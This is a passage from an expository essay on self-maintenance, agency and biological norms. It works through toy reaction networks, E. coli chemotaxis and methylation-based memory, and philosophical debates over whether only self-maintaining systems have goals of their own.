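Both species increase by one per second at rates of 3, 2 and 1 per second, and stay constant at rates of 2, 2 and 2. The reactions also produce only *F* and *A*, so the pair is an organisation. If the inflow stops, *v*₁ is zero and the food declines whenever the second reaction runs, so the pair is no longer self-maintaining.

A reaction network can fail to maintain itself even if every species consumed by one reaction is produced by another. Busseniers and colleagues give the example of 2*a* → *b* and *b* → *a*. Each species is made from the other, but it takes two *a* to make one *b*, which yields only one *a*. Each cycle therefore halves the amount of *a*, so eight become four, then two, then one.

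Food alone trivially meets the definition of an organisation, because without *A* the only reaction is the inflow, and food piles up unused. The definition also requires only that suitable rates exist, whereas the actual rates depend on how much of each species is present. Busseniers and colleagues cite a theorem that the species present in any steady state form an organisation. The converse is false, because an organisation may never reach a steady state or may collapse after a small disturbance.

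To see how it can fail, suppose that food also spoils. The pair is still an organisation, since rates of 4 for the inflow, 2 for the conversion and 1 for each loss make both species increase. Now let the rates depend on the amounts. Ten units of food flow in per hour, food spoils at a rate of 0.5 per hour, and *A* decays at a rate of *δ* per hour:

d*F*/d*t* = 10 − 0.1*FA* − 0.5*F*

d*A*/d*t* = 0.1*FA* − *δA*.

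If *δ* is 1, the system settles at 10 units of food and 5 of *A*. If someone removes four of the five units of *A*, less food gets used, so the food builds up and *A* grows back to 5. But if *δ* is 2 or more, *A* dies out, because even with no *A* to consume it, the food settles at 20 units, where each unit of *A* produces only 2 new units per hour.

This network also regulates its food level. If the inflow doubles to 20 units an hour, *A* rises from 5 to 15, but the food returns to 10. This happens for the same reason as in the heated room with an accumulated error. *A* grows whenever there are more than 10 units of food and shrinks whenever there are fewer, so the logarithm of *A* tracks the running total of the food's deviations from 10. An observer who looked only for persistence might conclude that the network's goal was to keep the food at 10 units, although *A* is what the network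 makes more of.

### The autogen

The toy network lasts only because something outside it keeps supplying food. Busseniers and colleagues point out that autocatalysis is positive feedback, so with a limited supply it speeds up until the food is gone, and then collapses. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed a molecular system, which he calls an autogen, that would stop before this happened.

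An autogen combines two processes. In one, molecules catalyse each other's production and release a by-product. In the other, the by-product molecules join into a shell, much as protein units form the coat of a virus. The by-product is most concentrated around the catalysts, so the shell tends to form there and is likely to trap some of them. Once the shell is complete, no food can enter and production stops. If a knock later breaks the shell where there is food, the catalysts again make more of themselves and more by-product, and a new shell forms. Two shells may form, in which case the autogen has reproduced.

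Either process alone eventually stops, because catalysis uses up the food and shell-building uses up the by-product. García-Valdecasas, who defends Deacon's theory, argues that when the two are linked, each counteracts the other's tendency to run out. He thinks such a system begins to act for its own benefit, which is a much stronger claim than saying it would last.

The autogen would last in both of the ways described at the start of this section. It is inert like a rock while its shell is closed, but depends on continued activity like a flame once the shell breaks. Damage to the shell starts the repair by letting food in. If the shell breaks where there is no food, however, the catalysts drift apart. To reduce this risk, Deacon has suggested a variant whose shell weakens when food molecules stick to its surface.

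Nobody seems to have built an autogen. Virus coats assemble themselves in test tubes, and chemists have made sets of molecules that catalyse each other's formation, so both halves of the proposal are realistic. The difficulty is finding catalysts whose by-product forms a shell of the right size before the catalysts disperse.

### Approaching the edge

Suppose that, in the network with food that spoils, warmth makes *A* decay faster. When *δ* is 1, the network settles at 5 units of *A*. When *δ* is 1.9, it settles at about 0.26 units, and a slightly higher *δ* would end it. In both conditions the network makes as much *A* as it loses, and *F* and *A* form an organisation. A description that records only whether the system is producing itself therefore doesn't distinguish the two conditions.

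Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argues that autopoiesis, or self-production, is all-or-nothing, because a system either has this organisation or has lost it. The concept therefore does not explain how conditions could be better or worse for a system that is still alive, or why the system would act against a danger before it was killed. Di Paolo proposes that a system also needs adaptivity, the capacity to detect and counter a drift towards the edge of its viable region (the set of states in which it can go on existing).

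A real example is how many cells respond to heat. When a cell gets too hot, its proteins start to lose their shape. The damaged proteins occupy molecules that otherwise limit the production of repair proteins, so more damage leads to more repair, and production falls again as the damage clears. The cell is using feedback to control a quantity its survival depends on. The toy network has no such feedback, because when warmth makes *A* scarcer, the scarcity does not slow its decay.

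The toy network recovers when someone removes most of its *A*, but by one test this doesn't count as adaptivity. The test, which also separated the Watt governor from the marble, is whether one can disconnect the correcting part while the rest still works. Biologists can disable the heat response in some cells, which then live in mild conditions but die in heat that they would otherwise survive. In the toy network, the same reaction produces and restores *A*, so nobody could remove the recovery and leave the production. The network tolerates some disturbances, but it doesn't regulate its distance from the edge.

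Di Paolo is right that the definition of autopoiesis doesn't include adaptivity, because a system in a constant environment could produce itself indefinitely without it. A defender of autopoiesis could reply that self-production still brings adaptivity with it, since a cell that didn't adapt would soon die. This is probably true of most cells in changing surroundings.

Ashby's homeostat is not adaptive in this sense, because it changes its settings only after a variable has left its limits. A cell has to start correcting while it is still inside its viable region.

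### What a flame has at stake

A thermostat can fail to hold its target temperature without affecting its own survival. In most mammal species, an animal would die if its body temperature fell to 5 degrees, and its temperature control would stop too. A self-maintaining system therefore has something at stake, in the limited sense that its continued existence depends on what it does. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes some outcomes good or bad for the system.

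A candle flame needs wax to keep burning, but it cannot change what it does when the wax runs low. Nothing in the flame measures how much wax is left or records how much there was a minute ago. It also has only one activity, so such information could not switch it to another. If a full candle stands two centimetres from one that is burning out, the flame will spread to it only if a draught happens to blow it that way.

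## How the three capacities work together in a bacterium

*Escherichia coli* is a rod-shaped gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. When it runs short of sugar, it can swim to a place that has more, whereas a candle flame cannot move to a full candle even two centimetres away. The bacterium builds and repairs its own parts, corrects its course by feedback and keeps a trace of the recent past. Biologists can disable some of these capacities while leaving others working, which helps show what each one contributes.

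### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by using motors to turn several long filaments called flagella. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell along a fairly straight run at about 20 micrometres a second. A run lasts about a second on average. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a nearly random direction.

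The cell can only prolong runs that happen to lead towards the sugar, because it cannot aim its next run. Suppose a cell moving along a line runs for 1.2 seconds when it is heading up the gradient and for 1 second when it is heading down. Each pair of runs takes it up 24 micrometres and down 20, so it gains 4 micrometres in 2.2 seconds. Its average progress is less than a tenth of its swimming speed, but still more than 50 body lengths a minute.

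The concentration hardly differs between the two ends of such a small cell, so the cell compares concentrations at different times. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*. They suddenly mixed the bacteria into a solution with more attractant (a chemical they swim towards). The new solution was uniform, so no direction led to more attractant, yet for a while the bacteria hardly tumbled. After a sudden drop in concentration, they tumbled more than usual. Bacteria in the same solution can therefore behave differently depending on the concentration they were in just before, which requires memory.

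This movement up a chemical gradient, called chemotaxis, needs no map. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, point out that the bacterium registers only a series of rises and falls in concentration, and cannot tell how far or in what direction it has moved. Unlike a desert ant, which can walk straight back to its nest, *E. coli* has no record of where it started.

### How methylation stores the recent past

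Clusters of receptors on the cell bind molecules from outside. Active receptors signal through a protein called CheY, which makes the motors turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles often when receptor activity is high. When an attractant binds, receptor activity falls within a fraction of a second and the cell tumbles less often.

A slower process then restores the activity. The enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes them more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the methyl groups. After the concentration rises, the receptors gain methyl groups until these cancel the effect of the extra attractant. Methylation therefore reflects the concentration in the recent past, while binding reflects the concentration now, so activity is low when there is more attractant now than a few seconds ago.

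A simplified model makes this more exact. Let *a* be the fraction of receptors that are active and *m* the level of methylation. Let *s* be the concentration counted in doublings, so that *s* rises by one whenever the concentration doubles. With time in seconds and round numbers,

*a* = 0.3 + 0.1(*m* − *s*)

d*m*/d*t* = 0.3 − *a*.

Methylation settles only when *a* is 0.3, whatever the concentration. If the concentration suddenly doubles, *a* drops to 0.2 and then recovers, getting halfway back in about 7 seconds. By the end, *m* has risen by one, which exactly offsets the doubling. This is integral control, as in the heated room, because the change in *m* is the running total of activity's shortfall from 0.3.

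In 1997 the physicists Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler explained how cells could do this without precisely tuned amounts of each enzyme. In their model, CheR adds tags at a steady rate *R*, while CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate *Ba*. Methylation stops changing when *a* equals *R*/*B*. A cell with more CheR has a different resting activity, but it still returns exactly to that activity after a change in concentration. If the rate of removal depended instead on how many tags the receptors carried, the resting activity would vary with the concentration.

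Uri Alon and colleagues tested the prediction in 1999 by varying the amount of CheR in living cells, up to about fifty times the normal level. They exposed the cells to a large dose of the amino acid aspartate and measured how often the cells tumbled. The resting rate of tumbling and the recovery time both changed greatly with the amount of CheR, but the cells still returned almost exactly to the rate they had before the dose. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues identified the mechanism as integral control and argued that any equally robust form of exact adaptation must contain it. Cells do not adapt exactly to every attractant, however. For example, they recover only partially from high levels of the amino acid serine.

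Integral control left the heated room slightly too cold for as long as the weather kept getting colder. The same kind of lag, a defect in a thermostat, helps the bacterium find food. If a cell climbs steadily so that the concentration doubles every 100 seconds, *m* never quite catches up with *s*, and *a* stays at 0.29 instead of 0.3. If the cell's receptors adapted instantly, it would get no signal that it was climbing.

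Methylation keeps the receptors' activity steady, but not the cell's position or its food supply. To move towards sugar, the cell depends on brief departures from the resting level of activity.

### A hundredth of a bit a second

These departures are very small. In the model, a one-second run up the same gradient lowers the activity by only about 0.001, a change that random fluctuations in the cell can easily hide. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021), Henry Mattingly and colleagues derived the maximum speed at which a cell could climb a gradient for a given rate of gathering information. They then measured both the rate and the speed, and found that the cells gathered very little information but climbed at close to the maximum speed that information allowed.

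Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, put the information rate at about 0.01 bits a second in a gradient a centimetre long. Suppose a cell had to guess once a second whether it was heading up or down the gradient. It would be right 50 per cent of the time with no information and at most 56 per cent of the time with 0.01 bits, whereas with a full bit it could always be right.

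The 2021 limit concerns only how well *E. coli* uses the information it has. A separate physical limit applies to how much information it can gather, because attractant molecules reach the receptors at random. Earlier researchers had argued that this randomness limited *E. coli*'s sensing, but Mattingly and colleagues found that the limiting factor is inside the cell, because the cells acquire orders of magnitude less information than the arriving molecules could provide.

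According to the commentary *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), a simulated cell that used the information from every arriving molecule climbed only a few times as fast as a real one. The guessing example suggests why the gain is not larger. Four times as much information only doubles the advantage over chance, raising the best possible score from 56 to 62 per cent.

### Removing one capacity at a time

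A cell without CheR has few tags on its receptors and hardly ever tumbles, while a cell without CheB has too many and tumbles almost constantly. A mutant that lacks both enzymes is more informative because it can still both run and tumble under some conditions. When attractant arrives, it tumbles less, and it continues to do so because nothing restores the activity of its receptors.

Suppose a cell lacks adaptation, so its chance of tumbling depends only on the present concentration. If it starts halfway up a gradient, its upward runs tend to be longer than its downward ones because they take it to places where it tumbles less, so on average it moves up at first. But it leaves the richest area on long runs as easily as it entered. If its speed is constant and each tumble gives it a random direction, it eventually spends equal time in equal-sized parts of the dish, with no tendency to stay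 in the richer ones. The initial climb may explain why mutants without either enzyme still showed some chemotaxis, as Jeffry Stock and colleagues reported in 1985.

A mutant without CheY cannot direct its swimming toward places with more sugar. Its receptors still adapt, so it keeps a trace of recent concentrations, but the trace does not affect its motors, and the cell swims without tumbling. It can still regulate its internal chemistry, and it can grow in a well-stirred flask, where food is everywhere. Where food is unevenly spread, chemotaxis gives bacteria an advantage even over swimming at random.

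Removing energy does more damage. The motors run on a flow of protons into the cell, while the signal to tumble requires ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's chemistry. In 1974 the biochemist Julius Adler's laboratory found that bacteria depleted of ATP could still swim but no longer tumbled. If the proton flow also fails, the motors stop, and although the tags may stay on the receptors for a time, they no longer affect what the cell does.

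Control and memory therefore both need a working metabolism, while metabolism needs chemotaxis only when food is out of reach. Self-maintenance keeps the steering machinery running, but whether it also helps determine where the cell goes remains open.

### Swimming towards something inedible

Adler found in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food. Mutants unable to metabolise the sugar galactose still swam towards it, and some chemicals that the bacteria consumed readily did not attract them. He concluded that the cells detect attractants with receptors rather than responding to the benefit of consuming them. Experimenters now often use methyl-aspartate, an inedible relative of aspartate, because the cells do not change its gradient by consuming it.

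In a gradient of methyl-aspartate, *E. coli* shows the same plasticity and persistence as in a gradient of sugar. If the dish contained no food, it would keep climbing the gradient while it starved. Judged by movement alone, its target set is a high concentration of whatever binds to its receptors. Saying that the cell is really after food and has made a mistake requires a standard of success that the steering mechanism does not contain.

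### Establishing a norm and following it

In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) look in the cell's metabolism for a norm, a standard by which behaviour counts as success or failure. They distinguish the processes that establish a norm from the behaviour that follows it, a distinction they take from the French philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem.

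Their model represents a whole metabolism by a single substance *A*, which makes more of itself from food *F* and also decays. With their constants,

d*A*/d*t* = 0.5*FA*² − 0.075*A*³ − *A*.

If *F* stays at 1.4, a cell with more than about 1.76 units of *A* settles at 7.57 units and lives. A cell with less dies, even though it has just as much food. Making new *A* takes two existing units, so when *A* is scarce, production cannot keep up with decay. If *F* stays below about 1.1, every cell dies, however much *A* it starts with.

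These boundaries follow from the reaction rates, not from anyone's choice, and they divide the possible combinations of *A* and *F* into regions. In the viable region, the cell survives if its surroundings stay as they are. In what Barandiaran and Egbert call the precarious region, it is alive but will die unless it gets more food. (In the broader sense used earlier, the cell is precarious in both of these regions.) In the terminal region, no change can save it, because food cannot enter through the membrane fast enough.

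For each point in the precarious region, the model gives the smallest steady rise in food that would return the cell to safety in time. Barandiaran and Egbert call this set of requirements the normative field. Suppose that *F* is 1 and could rise immediately. A cell with 5 units of *A* would survive if *F* rose to just over 1.1, but a cell with 1 unit would need more than 2.15. The norm therefore comes in degrees, and a living cell can be in more or less trouble.

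Behaviour follows the norm if its effect on the cell's food supply correlates positively with the normative field. To illustrate this, Barandiaran and Egbert gave their cell a simple form of chemotaxis. The cell tumbles if the concentration of food, measured with some error, has fallen since a moment before, and otherwise it runs. They started three such cells at different distances from the food. One started in the precarious region, strayed away from the food, and still reached safety. Another moved towards the food but started too far away and died. It still followed the norm for much of the time, because it was moving in the right direction, though too slowly.

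Barandiaran and Egbert describe the norm as "virtual" because it concerns what would happen to the cell under other conditions, and they deny that it has any causal effect. In the simulation, *F* alone controls the cell's movement, while *A* determines whether the cell lives. The cell survives only because more food is always good for it in this model. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that the cell can follow its norms without detecting them.

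This explains what goes wrong with methyl-aspartate. *E. coli* responds to it with the same mechanism it uses in a sugar gradient, but the movement does not improve the cell's food supply and so does not follow the norm. Whether behaviour follows a norm therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the cell.

### Letting metabolism steer

The blindness is not inevitable. In 2010 Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo published a model in which metabolism itself affects how a simulated cell moves. Such a cell would differ from one that relied only on receptors whenever attractants and food came apart:

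| Substance | Cell guided only by receptors | Cell guided by metabolism |
|---|---|---|
| Food that binds a receptor | Approaches | Approaches |
| Food that binds no receptor | Ignores | Approaches |
| Inedible chemical that binds a receptor | Approaches | Ignores |
| Poison that slows metabolism but binds no receptor | Ignores | Avoids |

A cell guided by metabolism could also exploit a new food as soon as it could digest it, without evolving a new receptor. But it would have to take in a substance and process it before responding, which could be too slow when a run lasts only a second. It could still make mistakes, for example by approaching something that speeds up its metabolism now but damages it later.

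Real bacteria use both methods. Barandiaran and Egbert cite experiments in which many species showed forms of chemotaxis that depend on metabolism. *E. coli* has a receptor called Aer, which responds to changes in the cell's own energy production and helps it find suitable levels of oxygen. The methyl-aspartate case is therefore evidence about only one of the pathways that steer *E. coli*, and the state of the metabolism can also affect where the cell swims.

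### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Barandiaran and colleagues combine self-maintenance and control in a definition of agency with three conditions. The first, individuality, requires that the system distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity. A cell does this by producing its components and membrane, but a gas in a container does not, because the container sets its limits.

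The second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be an active source of its interaction with its surroundings. The system must at times modulate the interaction by changing some of the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. It need not supply the energy, since that requirement would again exclude a soaring bird. A diver and someone who slips off a cliff fall in much the same way, but the diver started the fall with their own muscles. A kitten warmed by its mother fails this condition because the mother controls the warming.

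The third condition is normativity, which means that the system must regulate the interaction according to norms that arise from its own organisation. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from an individual and supply their own energy, but they do not count as actions because they serve no such norm. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on metabolism meets all three conditions.

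They define agency relative to a particular interaction and require the modulation to help maintain some of the processes that make up the system. Read strictly, this makes *E. coli* an agent when it climbs a sugar gradient but not when it climbs a gradient of methyl-aspartate. This is awkward because an agent is supposed to be able to fail to meet a norm. If only helpful modulations count, the cell in methyl-aspartate has not acted at all, so it cannot have acted badly. The definition could instead require that the modulation usually helps, but then whether the cell is an agent would depend on other occasions, or on its ancestors, and not only on what it is doing now.

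The definition allows other networks of processes that sustain one another, such as habits or patterns of brain activity, in place of metabolism.

### Agency as anticipation

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, separate four conditions that other accounts often run together:

- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates the constraints it depends on, while matter and energy flow through it.
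- **Goal-directedness:** the system tends towards states in which it can survive. This is narrower than the sense used so far and would exclude a homing missile.
- **Agency:** the system adjusts its interaction with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- **Open-endedness:** the system can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

They start from a diagram of a cell that makes and assembles its own parts, senses its surroundings and responds, then delete relations from it to study how such capacities depend on one another. Without sensing and response, the diagram still describes an autonomous system, but one that cannot adjust its interactions with its surroundings. Further deletions leave other systems, including a network in which earlier products affect later reactions but which does not regenerate itself, and a loop of two processes that maintain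 each other, much like Deacon's autogen.

The diagrams form a partial order, in which one ranks below another if the second has all of the first's relations and possibly more. The network with a trace of its past and the self-maintaining loop each have something the other lacks, so neither ranks above the other.

López-Díaz and Gershenson require anticipation for agency because they think weaker criteria count too many systems as agents. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour. Requiring the system to produce its own norms excludes the thermostat, whose sensor and target come from its makers. But a self-maintaining system might still only restore itself after each disturbance. They argue that an agent selects between ways of interacting with its surroundings before the relevant future state arrives.

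A cell can anticipate in this way without a separate part that makes predictions, because its processes run at different speeds. The slower ones, such as methylation, carry traces of the past that influence what faster ones, such as binding, do next. But every cell has fast and slow processes, and López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that a self-producing organisation already contains a primitive form of anticipation once it unfolds in time. The line between autonomy and agency therefore depends largely on their further requirement that the system can sense its surroundings and revise how it responds.

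López-Díaz and Gershenson insist that the order of their four conditions describes which relations a system has, not the sequence in which they evolved. A lineage can skip a condition, lose one or leave part of the work to another organism, as a virus does when it relies on its host to copy it. A machine can pursue an assigned goal without being autonomous, so a system can have one capacity without the others that usually accompany it in cells. They undermine this a little by also calling the conditions "nested" thresholds, which would mean that anything that met a later condition also met all the earlier ones. They can defend that only for the route they think cells illustrate.

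By their criterion, *E. coli* is a borderline agent. A cell prolongs a run because the sugar concentration has been rising, which helps only if the rise continues, and it responds before the extra sugar has fed its metabolism. It also makes the receptors and enzymes involved. But it can barely revise the link between them during its life, except by changing how much of each receptor it makes.

*E. coli* also anticipates which enzymes it will need. In the gut it usually meets the sugars lactose and maltose in that order, and in 2009 Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported that lactose makes it start producing the proteins for using maltose. This response was weaker in bacteria that had evolved for hundreds of generations on lactose without maltose. It had weakened through selection among many cells, not because any single cell had learned that maltose was no longer coming.

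## Whether only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own

A bacterium that climbs a gradient of methyl-aspartate while it starves seems to be making a mistake. So does a torpedo that chases a decoy, but that mistake matters to the navy that fired the torpedo, not to the torpedo. Some philosophers of biology explain the difference by saying that the bacterium maintains itself and therefore has goals of its own. Their argument has four premises:

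1. Goal-directed behaviour can fail, so it has a standard of success.
2. A thermostat's standard comes from its designer or user.
3. A precarious system, which lasts only while it is active, fixes by that activity which conditions it must meet.
4. Nothing else supplies a standard that belongs to the system.

Therefore only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own.

The conclusion makes self-maintenance necessary for having such goals, not sufficient. Someone who accepts it can still deny that a candle flame has any.

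### Missing a target

*Organizational accounts of malfunction* (Barandiaran, 2025) argues that talk of functions makes sense only where something can go wrong. It contrasts a heart that loses its rhythm, which is working badly, with a planet that drifts out of a regular orbit, which does nothing wrong. The first premise applies the same idea to goals.

A system can fail, in some sense, to reach any target set. If an astronomer picks positions within a thousand kilometres of the old orbit as the target, the planet misses it. But the astronomer could have picked a different target, so the argument needs a standard that doesn't depend on an observer's choice.

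Although an attractor doesn't depend on anyone's choice, it can't be the standard either, as the overshooting machine of 1943 showed. Barandiaran and Rama add that if goals were attractors, the main goal of every living thing would be to die. The first premise is therefore plausible only if being directed at a goal requires more than persistence and plasticity.

The second premise seems obvious for a thermostat. When its owner uses it as a paperweight, it succeeds if it holds down paper. Barandiaran says that artefacts lose their functions without the people who design, use and repair them.

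However, a standard can come from outside and still become one's own. If a girl's parents make her practise the piano, playing badly may come to matter to her. This explains why the standard is now hers better than the fact that she would go on correcting her mistakes if her parents lost interest. A thermostat also goes on correcting the temperature after its owner moves out, but the temperature doesn't matter to it. On this explanation, the second premise relies on the third.

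A thermostat could also have something at stake. Suppose a thermostat in a mountain hut runs on a battery that fails below −20 degrees, so it keeps itself running by heating the hut. Its dial is set to 20, but it only needs the hut to stay at −20 or above. A standard based on what it needs would therefore not distinguish a hut at 10 degrees from one at 20, although the thermostat responds to that difference. A defender of the argument can reply that the thermostat isn't self-maintaining in the relevant sense, because it doesn't build or repair its parts. But the bacterium does build its parts, and its response to methyl-aspartate shows a similar gap between what it needs and what it steers towards.

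### From "must" to "ought"

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) briefly state the third premise in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*. They say that an organism and its parts "must behave in a specific way, otherwise it would cease to exist", and conclude that the conditions for the organism's existence are the norms of its activity.

Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, accepts that organisms exist only under certain conditions but denies that norms follow from those conditions. Rain exists only if the sun warms water, yet nobody concludes that the sun ought to warm water or that doing so is its function. Corti asks why organisms should be different.

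The usual answer is closure, meaning that the parts of an organism keep one another in existence, as the membrane and the enzyme do in the imaginary compartment. The sun, by contrast, doesn't depend on the rain. Corti replies that mutual dependence is only two causal facts. If the membrane's dependence on the enzyme doesn't imply that the enzyme ought to do anything, adding the enzyme's dependence on the membrane doesn't imply it either. Closure shows that the conditions arise inside the system, but that alone doesn't make them norms.

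Corti suggests two reasons the argument still seems convincing. People already care more about living things than about rain, and phrases such as "what the system must do to survive" come from talk about human action, where they imply intentions.

The philosopher Justin Garson gives a related counterexample. In panic disorder, fear makes the heart race, and noticing the racing heart causes more fear. The attack helps to maintain itself, but it would be odd to say that the patient's heart ought to race to keep the attack going. A defender could answer that a panic attack is not a separate system and harms the person who has it. Corti thinks the example reveals the deeper problem that no description of how a system maintains itself implies what any part of it ought to do.

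Barandiaran answers a related worry by treating norms as conditions of possibility rather than as causes. We can observe an organism only because its parts have met these conditions so far. But this argument doesn't answer Corti, because rain also exists only because the sun has warmed the water.

Barandiaran's account is more successful at explaining how a living system can do badly. Survival alone can't be the standard because it is all-or-nothing, a point Di Paolo made about autopoiesis. Saborido, Moreno and Mossio dealt with this by adding a second set of norms for regulation. In their example, danger makes the heart pump harder, and a coronary artery malfunctions if it can't widen in response. Barandiaran objects that, on their account, an artery too stiff and narrow even for a body at rest would not count as malfunctioning, because no signal to change has reached it.

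He instead uses the normative field from his earlier model with Egbert, which comes in degrees and so allows for several kinds of failure. If an animal is too cold, its temperature control may warm it too slowly, cool it further or do nothing. The field also applies when one part compensates for another. If one kidney is damaged, the other can keep the blood clean, but years of extra work scar it, and this scarring shows that the first kidney is malfunctioning.

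The third premise is therefore partly right, because what an organism needs to stay alive is a detailed matter of fact, and a doctor can use it as a standard without answering Corti. But these needs do not by themselves make staying alive the organism's goal, since a bridge also needs certain bolts to stay standing, and standing is not its goal.

Corti leaves room for some replies. One is to stipulate that these conditions count as norms and defend the stipulation by how much it explains, but this makes it less clear that the norms are objective. Another is to add that the organism's existence is valuable, which resembles Bedau's view of the marble. That claim needs its own defence, and it may not fit a purely scientific account.

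### Standards from selection and learning

The fourth premise rules out every other source of standards, the main one being natural selection. According to selected-effect theories, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed, a part is supposed to do whatever led selection to favour earlier parts of its kind. Hearts are supposed to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals to survive and reproduce. The sound of the heartbeat gave no such help, so a silent heart that pumped well would not be faulty.

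This explains the bacterium's mistake. Selection presumably favoured the receptor that binds methyl-aspartate because swimming towards similar chemicals led earlier bacteria to food. Swimming towards methyl-aspartate in the experimenters' dish doesn't lead to food, so it fails by a standard that neither the experimenters nor the bacterium chose.

Barandiaran lists several objections. One is that the theory may be circular, since a trait has to be useful before selection can favour it. This is not a strong objection, because selection requires only a useful effect, which can become a function later. Another objection is that past selection doesn't affect how a heart works now. That is true, but the normative field doesn't act on the cell either, as Barandiaran and Egbert accept.

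New traits are a harder case for selected-effect theories. If a mutation lets one bacterium digest a sugar its ancestors could not, the new enzyme has no selected function at first, even if it keeps the cell alive. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a more extreme case, in which lightning happens to assemble an exact copy of a living man. The copy's heart would have no selected function, although he would die if it stopped. Selected-effect theorists can accept this result, but it shows that their standard differs from that of self-maintenance.

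A defender of the fourth premise could say that selection's standard belongs to the lineage and not to the individual. But the defender can't also object that selection fails to produce a real "ought", because Corti makes the same objection to both the selection and self-maintenance theories. Both rely on causal facts, the first that earlier hearts spread because they pumped, and the second that this body would die without a pump.

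Fred Dretske derived standards from learning, which happens within one individual's life. Suppose a rat hears a tone whenever pressing a lever will bring food. A brain state occurs when the tone sounds, and because pressing then brings food, this state comes to cause pressing. The state now has the function of indicating the tone. If a similar sound triggers this state, the rat has made an error by a standard that its own history produced.

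Such a standard belongs to the rat at least as clearly as its metabolic needs do, and the two can differ. Rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but gives them no energy. Defenders of self-maintenance can ask why sweetness rewards a rat, and the answer probably involves the food its ancestors needed. But that explains the reward by past selection, not by what the rat's body needs now. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest of the four, unless "belongs to the system" already means "comes from the system's self-maintenance", in which case the argument is circular.

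### A bee's sting and a salmon's migration

An animal's behaviour can correct for disturbances without preserving the animal. A honeybee follows a moving target, but when it stings a bear, the barbs catch in the bear's skin, the sting tears out of the bee's body, and the bee dies. A sockeye salmon returning from the sea stops eating, swims up a river, keeps trying to get past a waterfall, then spawns and dies within weeks.

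Selected-effect theories can explain these cases, because the sting protects a colony of relatives and the migration leads to young. Theories based on self-maintenance already had a similar problem with reproductive organs, since semen surely has a function but does nothing to keep a male alive.

Gerhard Schlosser and Peter McLaughlin count a trait as functional if its effects help to produce the same type of trait again, whether in the same body or in another. Saborido and colleagues object that a tumour also produces more of itself, and few people would say that this gives it a function. Craig Delancey objects that a heart helps to maintain itself, while semen helps to produce semen in another body, so he proposes two kinds of function.

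Saborido and colleagues argue that reproduction contributes to a larger organisation that maintains itself in the same sense as an individual does. For a bee, that organisation could be the colony. Workers build the comb and feed the larvae, which grow into the next workers, so a colony depends on its own activity much as a cell does.

The salmon fits less well. Its young depend on it, but it dies before they hatch and doesn't depend on them. Dependence runs from one generation to the next without coming back to the same fish. One can say that it comes back to the same kind of fish, but that is the step from individual to type that worried Delancey.

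Even where there is a convincing larger self-maintaining system, attributing the goal to it changes whose goal it is. If the sting serves the colony's goal of maintaining itself, the bee is like a white blood cell. That may be the right way to think about bees, but it doesn't explain how the individual bee that chases the bear could have the goal of driving it off.

### Habits that maintain themselves

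Barandiaran and Rama offer another way to separate goals from bodily survival. They argue that habits can maintain themselves too, because each time an animal acts on a habit, it strengthens the connections in its brain and body that produce it. They compare a single habit to a parasite. But in an animal with many habits that support one another, the whole network can thrive or break down. For example, a man who cycles to work may as a result keep fit, sleep well and look after his bicycle, all of which make it easier to keep cycling.

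This network's conditions differ from those of metabolism. Barandiaran and Rama treat maintaining the network as the most general goal, with more specific goals nested below it. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. He needs both the drink and the glass, but he can get the drink from the fridge, a shop or a café. Failure at one level affects what he does at the next. If the shop has no ginger ale, he tries the café, and if every source fails, he has to give up ginger ale and find something else that would make him feel at ease at the party.

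They call behaviour teleological when it is directed at a goal of the agent's own, and they give three requirements for it. The first is initiation, which means that the goal must begin to shape the behaviour. If a woman comes across a 50-euro note while out walking, bending down to pick it up is directed at the note, but her walk up to that point was not.

Modulation is their term for adjusting behaviour to the goal while pursuing it. The walker's muscles compensate for wind and loose stones, and if the road is closed she takes another. Modulation covers what Nagel called persistence and plasticity.

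Termination concerns what happens when the behaviour stops. After a success, the agent should move on to something else. After a failure, it should try again with some change, try another method, or give up for another goal that makes sense given the rest of its life. A broken washing machine that repeats the same programme does none of these. A robot that halts at the end of a task doesn't clearly meet the requirement either, since it may only have reached the last of its instructions. The agent must be disposed to respond in all these ways, though it doesn't have to do so on any one occasion.

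Barandiaran and Rama apply the requirements to a well-known mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches at A again.

The infants' search for the toy meets the requirements. In one experiment, infants already on their way to an object changed course when the experimenters moved it. After searching in the wrong place, infants look more at the adults, which suggests they expected to find the toy. They may repeat the error for several trials but eventually search at B. Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a conflict between the habit of reaching towards A, which tends only to repeat itself, and the goal of getting the toy.

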